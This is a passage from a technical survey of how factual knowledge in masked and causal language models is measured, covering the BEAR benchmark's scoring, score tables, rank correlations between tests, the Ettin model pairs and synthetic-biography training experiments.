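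p(answer | subject) × p(subject | answer) = p(subject) × p(answer | subject)² / p(answer)

A causal model ranks candidates by p(answer | subject). The masked score ranks them by the square of that probability divided by how common the answer is in general. Suppose a model gives a footballer a 30% chance of having been born in London and a 20% chance for Leeds, while for footballers in general it gives London 20% and Leeds 2%. The causal score picks London, but the masked score picks Leeds, because 0.2² / 0.02 is 2 and 0.3² / 0.2 is 0.45. A causal and a masked model with the same probabilities could therefore give different answers in BEAR.

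The bias against common answers could even help masked models, because every answer in BEAR is correct equally often, so guessing the common one does not improve a model's score. Real models will not meet the simplifying assumptions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Because the link between subject and answer enters the masked score twice, the gaps between candidates should also be too large. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found something similar in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. They compared each model's confidence (the winning sentence's share, as in the Uganda table) with how often it was right. RoBERTa-base and the causal model OPT-125m have the same number of parameters and almost the same accuracy (16.0% and 15.6%), but RoBERTa's confidence differed from its accuracy by 48 points on average, compared with 30 for OPT. They attribute this mainly to masked models lacking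 a well-defined sentence probability. They still consider the score good enough for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is all that BEAR's accuracy figures require.

### The facts in the test

Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and removed two-thirds of them by hand. They dropped relations whose answers change over time, such as where somebody lives, because these favour models whose training text dates from the same period as the test. They also dropped relations with incomplete records, such as what an object is made of, and relations too broad for a sensible template, such as Wikidata's "country", which covers ships, events and websites.

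They then removed subjects whose names contain the answer, and sampled the remaining facts so that within each relation every answer is correct equally often. The full version has 40,916 facts in 78 relations. The standard version, which most later work uses, has 7,731 facts in 60 relations and leaves out people and things whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. In 46 of its relations, several subjects share an answer, and each relation has a list of 5 to 25 candidate answers. The other 14 are one-to-one relations with 60 candidates each.

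Random choice scores 4.7%. Unlike on LAMA, a rule that always gives the same answer does no better.

A perfect model would still score below 100%. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 random facts from the full version against other sources and confirmed 96 of them. About 11% had more than one right answer among the candidates, compared with 35% for LAMA's T-REx facts. Wiland and colleagues expect the standard version to have fewer of these problems because it covers better-known subjects.

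The BEAR paper also tested BioGPT to check that the benchmark measures what a model learned from its training text. BioGPT has GPT-2's architecture but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. The two BioGPT models scored 10.8% and 13.6%, compared with 19.0% and 26.2% for GPT-2 models trained on web pages. Biomedical abstracts contain little about footballers and film directors, so the lower scores are reassuring. BioGPT still scored at least twice the chance level, which suggests that some answers can be guessed without knowing the fact.

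### Results for 22 models

Wiland and colleagues tested 16 causal and 6 masked models. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | BEAR score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13b | Causal | 13 billion | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Causal | 7 billion | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2b | Causal | 2 billion | 51.5 |
| OPT-30b | Causal | 30 billion | 47.9 |
| GPT2-xl | Causal | 1.6 billion | 26.2 |
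| GPT2-large | Causal | 812 million | 22.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.5 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 19.9 |
| OPT-350m | Causal | 350 million | 19.6 |
| GPT2-medium | Causal | 355 million | 19.0 |
| BERT-base | Masked | 109 million | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 125 million | 16.4 |
| OPT-125m | Causal | 125 million | 16.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Masked | 561 million | 14.3 |
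| GPT2 | Causal | 137 million | 13.5 |

Larger models did better in every family, though BERT-large, with three times the parameters of BERT-base, scored only 1.5 points higher. Newer models also did better at a given size. Gemma-2b beat OPT-30b, which is fifteen times larger and two years older. XLM-RoBERTa, which learned from text in many languages, did worst for its size, probably because BEAR's facts and templates are in English.

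BEAR averages over templates because wording still affects accuracy a good deal. BERT-base got 63% of the items right with "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain that gap, and Llama 2 showed no such drop.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a stricter rule that counts a fact only if the model gets it right with all three templates. Under this rule, GPT2 scored 7.1% and GPT2-medium 10.1%, roughly half their usual scores.

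### Whether masked models have an edge at equal size

Wiland and colleagues found that masked models did slightly better than causal models of the same size, and suggested that training on both sides of a word may capture facts more effectively. At around 350 million parameters, the two masked models in the table lead the two causal ones by 0.3 to 2.5 points. At around 120 million, BERT-base is ahead of both causal models, and RoBERTa-base ties with OPT-125m. The standard errors across templates are mostly 0.4 to 0.8 points, so some of these gaps are too small to mean much. One masked model, XLM-RoBERTa, shows a disadvantage instead.

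The models also learned from different text, which matters far more than a gap of two points. BEAR takes its facts from Wikidata and favors subjects that are well covered on Wikipedia, which supplied most of BERT's training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) trained causal models from scratch on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters reached 30.4%, and a Llama-style one with 360 million reached 34.4%, compared with 19.9% for BERT-large and 19.0% for the original GPT2-medium.

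Sindlinger and colleagues got a similar result by keeping the GPT-2 design and changing the training text. Under their strict rule, the model trained on Wikipedia scored 13.4%, and the one trained on a slightly larger sample of public-domain and openly licensed documents scored 3.6%. In Wikipedia, the two parts of a fact appeared together at least ten times for 3,221 of BEAR's facts, compared with only 601 in the other sample.

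The choice of training text can therefore change the score of a model of fixed size by ten points or more, and the 2024 comparison cannot support a claim about the training objective. Christoph and colleagues trained no masked models, so their results do not show that causal training is better either. The masked score favors less common answers, which is another reason for caution about small leads.

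### Scoring only the answer, and averaging

Scoring a whole sentence with a masked model takes one run per token, so hiding only the answer's tokens would save most of the computation. Wiland and colleagues tried this and found a clear and statistically significant drop in accuracy. The reason is easiest to see for a causal model when the answer comes first. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the score for "Kampala" does not depend on "Uganda", so the model would choose the same city for every country. For a masked model, answer-only scoring includes the prediction of "Kampala" but ignores how well the model can predict "Uganda" from "Kampala".

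Averaging the token scores instead of summing them also lowered accuracy. Wiland and colleagues explain this with the words "souvenir" and "gift". Suppose that in some sentence a model gives "so" a probability of 0.01, "uven" 0.5 and "ir" 0.99, while "gift", a single token, gets 0.1:

| Word | Sum of log-probabilities | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| souvenir | −5.31 | −1.77 |
| gift | −2.30 | −2.30 |

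"Gift" is about twenty times more probable than "souvenir", and the sum ranks it first. The average ranks "souvenir" first, because the last piece of a long word is nearly certain given the earlier pieces, which raises the average. Kassner and colleagues used averages with their closed lists for multilingual BERT, so their scores were probably biased towards long names.

Kissling and colleagues repeated both comparisons on newer models. Summing scores over the whole sentence gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) for both masked and causal models. Averaging improved calibration but reduced accuracy considerably. It also made confident answers almost impossible, since OPT-1.3b's confidence never rose above 50% when its scores were averaged over the whole sentence.

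### LM-Pub-Quiz and newer scores

*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) turns BEAR into a software library with a public leaderboard of causal and masked models. The library can test a finished model or test a model repeatedly during training, and it breaks the score down by subject area. In a comparison of RoBERTa-base, GPT2 and versions of both with extra training, every model did best on geography and worst on the arts and films. In the example on the LM Pub Quiz website, GPT2 scores 14.95% with a single template, compared with an average of 13.5% over three templates, so single-template scores should not be compared with published averages.

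Kissling and colleagues have since added two more templates per relation and tested more recent models. Their scores for older models come out slightly lower than in 2024, by about half a point for most:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | BEAR score, five templates (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7b | Causal | 7 billion | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | Causal | 8 billion | 62.2 |
| Gemma-3-12b (tuned) | Causal | 12 billion | 53.9 |
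| Qwen3.5-9B (tuned) | Causal | 9 billion | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2b | Causal | 2 billion | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-4b (tuned) | Causal | 4 billion | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (tuned) | Causal | 1 billion | 37.6 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (tuned) | Causal | 800 million | 21.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | Masked | 149 million | 16.8 |
| Gemma-3-270m (tuned) | Causal | 270 million | 15.5 |

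In 2024, newer models did better than older ones of the same size, but this no longer holds. Gemma-3-12b scores 8.5 points below the first Gemma-7b. Instruction tuning may explain part of the drop, since the "tuned" models have had it and it lowered Llama 2's accuracy in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Developers have also changed what they train small models on, and BEAR scores don't show how much each change contributed.

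ModernBERT-large matches Qwen3.5-0.8B with fewer than half the parameters, but this is weak evidence in favour of masked training. Llama-3.2-1B is only slightly larger than the Qwen model and scores 16 points more than either. ModernBERT-base scores below the much older and smaller BERT-base, which gets 18.1% on the same five templates.

### Choosing from a list is easier than answering

A model passes a BEAR item if it scores the right sentence higher than a few dozen others. It does not have to produce an answer such as "Kampala" on its own. Multiple-choice exams have the same weakness, since students often recognise an answer they couldn't have given unprompted.

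Scores depend heavily on the length of the candidate list. On BEAR's one-to-one relations, GPT2-large scored about 20% with all 60 candidates, and 49% when Kissling and colleagues cut each list to five. Guessing explains only part of this difference. If the model either knows a fact or picks at random, its scores imply that it knows 19% of the facts with the long list and 36% with the short one. The model must often have enough partial information to rule out some candidates, which leads it to the right answer more often when the list is short.

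Whether a model answers correctly also depends on which candidates are on the list. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models after deleting the sentences that support particular facts, and some unrelated answers became correct. For instance, if "Warsaw" had scored higher than "Prague" for the Czech Republic, removing text about Warsaw could make "Prague" the top answer without the model learning anything new about Prague.

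Some right answers are also educated guesses. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to accuracy against the number of training sentences that mention both parts of a fact. The curve gives 12% accuracy at zero sentences, well above chance. This is partly because their matching method misses some statements of a fact, but names probably also help models guess. Llama-2-13b put the death of Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist, in Turkey. He died in Sweden, but the same guess would have been right for most people with Turkish names.

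There are good replies to the objection. BEAR never shows the model the list of candidate answers. It scores each sentence separately, so the model cannot compare the options as a student in an exam can. The candidates are all of the right type, and the correct answers are balanced, so a model gains nothing by favouring one answer. Ploner and colleagues found that on the continent relation RoBERTa-base favours South America and Antarctica, while GPT2 favours Europe. Mistral-7B has an even stronger bias than GPT2 when the subject is just "it" or "the region", yet it answers correctly for 98% of the real subjects.

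Limiting the answers to the right type can matter a great deal. On LAMA's T-REx facts, BERT-base scored 31.3% by filling the blank freely and 40.5% by choosing from a list. Ploner and colleagues then trained it further on physics and materials-science abstracts, in several rounds:

| Score as a share of the starting score (%) | Free fill-in | Closed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one round | 24 | 72 |
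| After four rounds | 4 | 39 |

The free fill-in test overstates how much factual knowledge BERT lost. BERT's score fell by nearly 100%, but its top answers for Marie Curie's native language had become "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which are typical words in scientific abstracts rather than the names of wrong languages. The closed list excludes such words and shows a smaller, though still considerable, loss. Chance alone would keep the closed-list score at about 10% of its starting value, so the difference between the columns slightly overstates how much knowledge survived.

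*Beyond Questions* (2026) proposes dropping fixed answers altogether. A model would get open prompts such as "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King", and the facts in its reply would be checked. This tests what a model brings up unaided. It cannot show whether the model knows a fact that it left out, and it does not suit masked models. The paper treats reliable grading of such replies as an open problem.

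### Names that compete with each other

A model spreads its probability over all the ways of writing an answer, and BEAR checks only one. Suppose that for a person's birthplace, a model assigns a probability of 0.15 to "the United States", 0.10 to "America", 0.10 to "the US" and 0.20 to "Canada". The three names for the United States total 0.35, but if "the United States" is the only one of them on the list, Canada ranks first.

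Several of Llama-2-13b's errors on BEAR seem to come from how the correct answer was worded. The model scored "iOS is developed by Google" above "iOS is developed by Apple Inc.", 42% to 34%, although people usually just write "Apple". For the basketball player Gary Trent Jr., the template produced "was educated at the Duke University", which people don't normally say, and the model chose the University of Washington. For a question about a genus of lichens, the correct answer was the English name "Map lichen", but the model chose a different answer with a Latin name.

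Summing the probabilities of all the recorded names for each candidate would fix some of this. Wikidata lists these aliases and KAMEL accepts them, but LM-Pub-Quiz does not currently use them. Using several templates helps with awkward grammar but not with rarely used names. Summing is less straightforward for masked models, because their scores aren't probabilities and the total has no clear meaning.

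### The cost of scoring every sentence

The standard version of BEAR has roughly 200,000 sentences per template. A causal model needs one run per sentence, while a masked model needs one per token, so an eight-token sentence with 25 candidates takes 200 runs, whereas LAMA took one. Wiland and colleagues found that BERT-base took four times as long as GPT2, a causal model of about the same size.

This takes little computing time for small models. BERT-base takes about 16 minutes on one graphics card for the standard version and almost four and a half hours for the full one. OPT-6.7b took about 14 hours for the full version on a faster card. The time adds up when testers follow a model through training. Christoph and colleagues spent about a day testing 42 saved copies of one model with the full version, and they recommend using the standard version and fewer copies.

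*Masked Language Model Scoring* shows how to reduce the computation for masked models by training BERT further to estimate the whole pseudo-log-likelihood in one run. This changes the weights, which Wiland and colleagues rule out.

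## Whether the methods rank models in the same order

BERT-large scores about 32% on LAMA and 20% on BEAR. This difference matters little for finding which of several models has learned the most facts, as long as the harder test lowers every score without changing the order. If the order changes, something besides factual knowledge, such as how well a template suits a particular model, must be affecting the scores on at least one of the tests.

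There is little direct evidence on whether the methods rank models in the same order because, as Christoph and colleagues point out, most fact tests work on only one kind of model. Researchers have therefore compared the methods one part at a time, for instance by changing only the sentences or only the facts.

### Rank correlation

To measure how well two tests agree, a tester ranks the models on each test and calculates a rank correlation. In the most common version, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

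rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Four of the models that Wiland and colleagues tested on BEAR also appear in a study of fill-in tests by Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, which used LAMA's T-REx facts and templates:

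| Model | T-REx score (%) | T-REx rank | BEAR score (%) | BEAR rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 30 | 1 | 19.9 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT-base | 30 | 2 | 18.4 | 3 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.6 | 3 | 21.5 | 1 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.3 | 4 | 16.4 | 4 | 0 |

The two BERT models tie on T-REx, and BERT-large ranks first because its top ten answers included the right one slightly more often. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

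That is weak agreement, and four models are too few to conclude much from. Of the 24 possible ways to order four models, nine have a correlation of at least 0.4 with any given order, so a random ranking would agree at least this well 38% of the time. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between models. BERT-large beats RoBERTa-large by 24 points on T-REx but loses to it by 1.6 points on BEAR.

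When models' scores are very close, a trivial change can reverse their order. Zhao and colleagues tested BERT-base, BERT-large and a version of BERT-large trained by hiding all the tokens of a word together. Ordinary BERT can often restore the word piece "uven" from the pieces on either side, but the whole-word version cannot.

| Model | LAMA-UHN, one wording (%) | MyriadLAMA, average over wordings (%) |
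| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 24.0 | 11.0 |
| BERT-large | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 24.5 | 14.5 |

BERT-large leads on LAMA-UHN and the whole-word version leads on MyriadLAMA, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. But the tests hardly contradict each other here, because BERT-large's lead on LAMA-UHN before rounding is 0.06 points, or about 15 questions out of 24,643. The two models are practically tied on LAMA-UHN, which uses a single wording, while the whole-word version leads by 2.7 points on MyriadLAMA, which uses 100 templates per relation.

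### Templates against natural sentences

Shaier and colleagues asked whether masked models keep their order when natural sentences replace templates. They tested 16 masked models, of which seven were trained on general English, six on general English and then biomedical text, and three on biomedical text alone. For T-REx and for LAMA's facts about births and deaths, every template item has a matching Wikipedia sentence that states the fact. For example, the template for Tan Jiexi's birth year is "Tan Jiexi (born ____)", and the natural version is "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, ____ in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter". The model ranks every name in the dataset as a possible answer.

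The facts, models and scoring stay the same, so any change in order comes from the sentences. Both versions are masked-token probes, so the results show only how much the wording changes the ranking within that method. They cannot show whether masked-token probing and question answering rank models in the same order, because the comparison includes no question answering and no causal models.

Templates lowered the average score from 21% to 11% on T-REx and from 9.4% to 2.5% on births and deaths. BERT-large had the largest drop on T-REx, from 72% to 30% according to the paper's text, but the paper's results table gives 56% instead of 72%.

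Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences and templates often rank models differently. On births and deaths, Bioformer, a small biomedical model, came 7th of 16 with natural sentences and 15th with templates, while RoBERTa-base rose from 12th with natural sentences to 7th with templates. On T-REx, they write that RoBERTa-large fell from 7th to 12th. But the scores in their table put it 8th with templates, and the model in 12th place is a RoBERTa with extra training on medical papers. If the table is right, RoBERTa-large moved by only one place.

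BERT-large ranked first on both sets of facts and with both kinds of sentence, followed each time by BERT-base, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT), ALBERT-large and ALBERT-base (relatives of BERT that reuse the same weights in every layer). On the biomedical tests, the three purely biomedical models came first with both templates and natural sentences. Most changes in rank were among models that got almost nothing right. With templates, Bioformer answered about 0.1% of the birth and death items correctly, or roughly six, so two or three lucky answers could have moved it several places.

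A template repeats the same words around every subject, and Shaier and colleagues found that the models also repeated their answers more often with templates. Nearly all the successes on births and deaths came from one of the three templates, "[X] (born [Y])". Natural sentences, however, may contain hints, and BERT's training data included Wikipedia, so the exact sentence may have been in it. A higher score on natural sentences could therefore partly reflect memorized wording.

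One of their side experiments produced a clearer reversal. LAMA's 305 rewritten reading questions have 303 different answers, which served as the list of candidates. Shaier and colleagues extended the list to 8,827 names and changed nothing else:

| Model | 303 candidates (%) | 8,827 candidates (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 44 | 27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 14 | 0 |
| Bioformer | 12 | 6 |

RoBERTa-large was slightly ahead of Bioformer on the shortest list of names but got no answers right on the longest. The scoring method may partly explain this. Shaier and colleagues average the log-probabilities of a name's tokens, which favours long names, and RoBERTa's tokenizer splits names into more pieces than BERT's does. A longer list contains more long, wrong names that such a model can score above the correct one.

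### BEAR against LAMA on the same relations

Wiland and colleagues kept the scoring method fixed and changed the facts instead. They used the relations that BEAR and LAMA's T-REx share, with the same templates, and scored whole sentences on both. The models did worse on BEAR's facts, and the gaps between the models were smaller.

Wiland and colleagues suggest that models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT, have an advantage on LAMA over models such as GPT-2, whose training text excluded Wikipedia. For example, BERT-base did very well on T-REx's manufacturer relation but much worse on BEAR's version.

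BERT-base may instead have lost points in that example because it could no longer copy "Apple" from "Apple Watch". Most of LAMA's manufacturer items have the answer in the subject's name, and BEAR leaves such items out. The experiment changes the obscurity of the subjects, whether their names contain the answer, and the balance of the answers at once, so it cannot show which of these differences gave some models their lead on LAMA.

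The choice of facts affects the comparison even when the scoring stays the same. The switch to sentence scoring therefore may not be why BERT-large falls behind RoBERTa-large when the test changes from T-REx to BEAR. The order is also less reliable when models score within a point or two of each other, since a different set of templates could reorder them.

### Whether models know the same facts

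Two models can have the same score but get different facts right, which a rank correlation cannot detect. For each template, Zhao and colleagues listed the facts that each model got right and calculated what share of one model's facts the other model also got right. This share depends on which model's facts are the denominator. If model A gets 10 facts right, model B gets 40, and they share 8, then B gets 80% of A's facts right, but A gets 20% of B's.

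The three BERT models shared 69.1% of their facts on average. Three causal setups (Llama2-7B, its instruction-tuned version, and Phi3-mini) shared 68.7% without demonstrations. The average overlap between the BERT models and the causal models was 47.1%.

Much of this apparent difference between the facts that masked and causal models learn follows from their scores. The BERT models got about 12% of the items right and the causal models about 33%. Even if a causal model got all of BERT's correct items right, BERT would have only 12/33, or 36%, of the causal model's. The two overlaps would then be 100% and 36%, so their average can be at most 68%. For models within one group, whose scores are close together, the highest possible average is about 94%.

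| Comparison | Highest possible overlap (%) | Actual overlap (%) | Actual as a share of possible (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT models with each other | 94 | 69.1 | 74 |
| Causal models with each other | 94 | 68.7 | 73 |
| BERT models with causal models | 68 | 47.1 | 69 |

These limits are rough, because they use average scores and the overlap was measured one template at a time. But they give little sign that masked and causal models know different kinds of facts. If anything, the overlap within each group is lower than one would expect, since the BERT models all trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, and two of the three causal setups are the same model before and after tuning.

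### The disagreement over training objectives

The test results differ most on whether masked or causal training teaches a model more facts. On BEAR, masked models scored slightly higher than causal models of the same size. Causal models scored much higher than masked models in a test by Samuel (2024), *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, in which the models wrote out their answers.

Samuel compared two models from 2020: DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT with about 1.4 billion parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, rather than the better-known 175-billion-parameter one. Masked models aren't built to generate text, so Samuel's program adds three blanks and an end-of-text marker after the question, has DeBERTa fill only the first blank, keeps that token, adds a new blank, and repeats. It uses three blanks because with only one before the end marker, the model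 tends to predict a full stop.

These are the scores without examples and with the several examples that suited each task:

| Test (%) | GPT-3, no examples | DeBERTa, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | DeBERTa, several examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA | 19.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| Web Questions | 4.6 | 1.5 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| PIQA | 75.1 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
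| ARC, harder questions | 35.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| ARC, easier questions | 53.8 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.8 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 50.4 |

In the first three tests, the model writes an answer that must exactly match the recorded one. In the other four, it picks from a list of options, as in BEAR. DeBERTa's scores were roughly half of GPT-3's or lower on the first three tests and about the same on the other four.

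Without examples, DeBERTa beat GPT-3 on reading and language-understanding tasks, averaging 65.4% to GPT-3's 55.9%. Samuel thinks DeBERTa did worse on written facts because of masked training itself, since a masked model can often find the answer to a blank in the surrounding text and has less need to store it. Wiland and colleagues had instead guessed from BEAR's results that learning from both sides of a word captures facts better. Neither experiment can settle this, because the two models in each comparison also differ in other ways.

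One difference is the training text. DeBERTa learned from 78 gigabytes, including Wikipedia, books and web pages, while GPT-3 learned from several times as much, including 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages. But DeBERTa repeated its text dozens of times, processing about 1 trillion tokens to GPT-3's 300 billion, although it was trained to predict only 15% of them. More text probably exposed GPT-3 to more facts, and repetition probably helped DeBERTa remember the facts it saw. Both models trained on Wikipedia, which should cover many quiz questions, so I would not expect the text alone to explain a gap this large, but comparing only these two models can't show whether it does.

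The writing procedure may also have held DeBERTa back. Samuel tried several versions on translation from German to English. Two blanks gave a quality score of 22.4, three gave 23.7 and four gave 23.9, while an older method that repeatedly resamples words throughout the text scored below 3. A masked model's score can therefore depend heavily on the procedure used to generate text. Samuel also reused GPT-3's prompts for the question-answering tests. Including examples in the prompt to show the expected form of an answer more than doubled DeBERTa's score on TriviaQA, but GPT-3 gained as many points, so the gap did not close.

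The format of the test is harder to separate from its subject matter. The four multiple-choice tests mostly cover school science and everyday physical reasoning, while the three that require written answers cover names, dates and places. DeBERTa may do better on the multiple-choice tests because it only has to choose an answer, or because those questions depend less on memorised facts.

Even among tests with options, the scoring formula can decide which model wins. In ReCoRD, a reading test, the model picks the right name for a blank in a news story. GPT-3 scored 84.1% without examples. DeBERTa's score depended on how Samuel calculated the pseudo-log-likelihood:

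| Tokens hidden while scoring each token | DeBERTa on ReCoRD (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Only that token | 80.9 |
| That token and the next two | 87.1 |
| That token and the later pieces of its word (the version in BEAR) | 78.2 |
| That token and everything after it | 77.2 |

On ReCoRD, DeBERTa beats GPT-3 with Samuel's formula and loses with BEAR's. ReCoRD gives the model a text to read, so it does not measure stored facts, and the choice of formula may affect scores on BEAR's short sentences differently. Still, the nine-point difference between the two formulas is several times larger than the advantage masked models had on BEAR.

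### The Ettin pairs

Weller and colleagues built the Ettin models to remove most of these differences. The suite has a masked and a causal model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, learning schedule and training text. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, though the largest pair trained on only a third of that for lack of computing power. The masked models trained with 30% of the tokens hidden, then 15% in the last phase.

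If one model in such a pair scores higher on factual knowledge, the training text cannot be the reason, so the difference must come from the objective, the attention that goes with it, or the way of testing. In unmatched models, the training text alone can change a score by more than ten points, as it did on BEAR.

Weller and colleagues ran both kinds of model on TriviaQA, without documents or examples, and on several tests with options. They had the masked models write using Samuel's three-blank procedure. These are two of the tests:

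| Parameters | TriviaQA, masked (%) | TriviaQA, causal (%) | OpenBookQA, masked (%) | OpenBookQA, causal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 million | 0.1 | 2.6 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| 32 million | 0.2 | 3.8 | 34.8 | 28.2 |
| 68 million | 1.1 | 5.6 | 35.4 | 29.4 |
| 150 million | 1.6 | 11.2 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| 400 million | 6.4 | 18.3 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| 1 billion | 7.6 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 41.6 |

The causal model outscores the masked model on TriviaQA at every size, by a factor of almost three or more. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, so that random guessing would score 25%, the masked model scores higher at every size except the largest. Samuel found the same split, but here the training text cannot be the cause.

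Weller and colleagues write that the three-blank procedure has room for improvement, particularly in how it handles the end of an answer. For TriviaQA, they had to replace the end marker with a line break.

Another of their experiments suggests that the procedure, or something like it, accounts for part of the gap. They trained the finished masked models further as causal models, on 50 billion tokens of the same high-quality text used in their last training phase. The 400-million-parameter model's TriviaQA score rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, more than half the way to its causal counterpart's 18.3%. The 150-million-parameter model's score rose from 1.6% to 7.4%, compared with 11.2% for its causal counterpart. Since the text was not new, the most likely explanation is that the masked models had stored many of these answers but could not produce them by filling in blanks. But a second pass over the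 same text can also fix facts more firmly in the weights, so the gain is only suggestive.

The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. The 400-million-parameter causal model's score fell from 18.3% to 7.7% after 50 billion tokens of masked training. The model may have lost factual knowledge, or the drop may only reflect the problems of generating text by filling in blanks.

TriviaQA is the only test of this kind that Weller and colleagues ran on both the masked and the causal Ettin models. They did not run LAMA, BEAR or any other test built from fact triples. Researchers have scored ModernBERT, whose recipe the Ettin models follow, on BEAR, but it has no matching causal model, so its scores are little evidence about the effect of the training objective. BEAR works on both kinds of model and doesn't require them to generate text, so scoring the twelve Ettin models on it would be a much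 fairer test than anything in the 2024 comparison.

### Large gaps and small ones

How closely two tests agree depends heavily on which models they include. BEAR's results and those of Zhao and colleagues both include BERT-base, BERT-large and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, although the two teams used BERT versions that treat capital letters differently. Both tests rank the four models in the same order, for a rank correlation of 1. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the largest model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any reasonable test of knowledge would rank Llama 2 ahead of BERT.

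The same thing happens within one test. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 causal setups from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, both without demonstrations and with four in the same template. Their published scores give these rank correlations between the two conditions:

| Models compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, untuned | 1.0 |
| All 12 | 0.7 |
| The five with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.3 |

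Llama3-8B changes rank the most, from 11th of 12 without demonstrations to 3rd with them, probably because it rarely replied with just an answer when it had no demonstrations. A tester would make the same choice between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with or without demonstrations, but might choose differently among models of about 8 billion parameters.

The Ettin models separate the effect of size from the effect of the training objective. The rank correlation between TriviaQA and OpenBookQA scores is 1.0 among the six masked models and 0.94 among the six causal ones, because larger models generally score higher on both tests. Across all twelve models it falls to 0.25, because causal models do better on one test and masked models mostly do better on the other. The choice of test therefore matters most when comparing training objectives, which requires models of the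 same size.

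## How the training objective affects which facts can be retrieved

The Ettin pairs do not show why masked models write so few correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The cause is hard to establish with real training text, because nobody can trace every sentence in which a given fact appeared. Several teams have therefore trained models on invented facts, which lets them control how often each fact appears and in what wording and order.

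### Memorising the text and failing the questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city where that employer is based. Each biography covers these in six sentences, and a program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then places her early years in Princeton, NJ.

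A causal model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters was trained on all the biographies until it predicted the tokens that state the facts with well over 99% accuracy. It was then trained further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested on the same questions about the other half. It had been trained on the test group's biographies but not on any questions about them. Only exact matches counted as correct.

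| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One, facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
| One, facts in random order | 4.4 |
| Five, different wording, same order | 41 |
| Five, same wording, random order | 70 |
| Five, different wording, random order | 96.6 |

When the training data had one biography per person, the model could recite the text but answered nine questions in ten incorrectly. Using a model with 682 million parameters and training it on each biography 1,350 times did not help. The model did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still answered only 33% of those questions correctly.

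Allen-Zhu and Li investigated where the model stored facts by training linear classifiers to predict a person's employer from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. They tested the classifiers at six points in each biography, each just before a fact. For the model trained on one biography per person, accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. For the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right from the first point, when little more than the person's name had appeared.

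The model trained on one biography per person had in effect learned that someone with a particular name, birth date, university and major works at Meta Platforms. A question supplies only the name, which was not enough for the model to retrieve the employer. When the order of the facts varies, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer, so the model learns to rely on it.

Another classifier received the hidden state for the name alone. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer, which suggests the wording of the questions was not the obstacle.

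Accuracy on questions about a person also depends on the training text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each person in that group still had only a single shuffled biography. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6% with one biography each. A model that has memorised all of its training text can therefore still score low on a question-answering test because of how that text presents the facts.

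### The same network trained by masking

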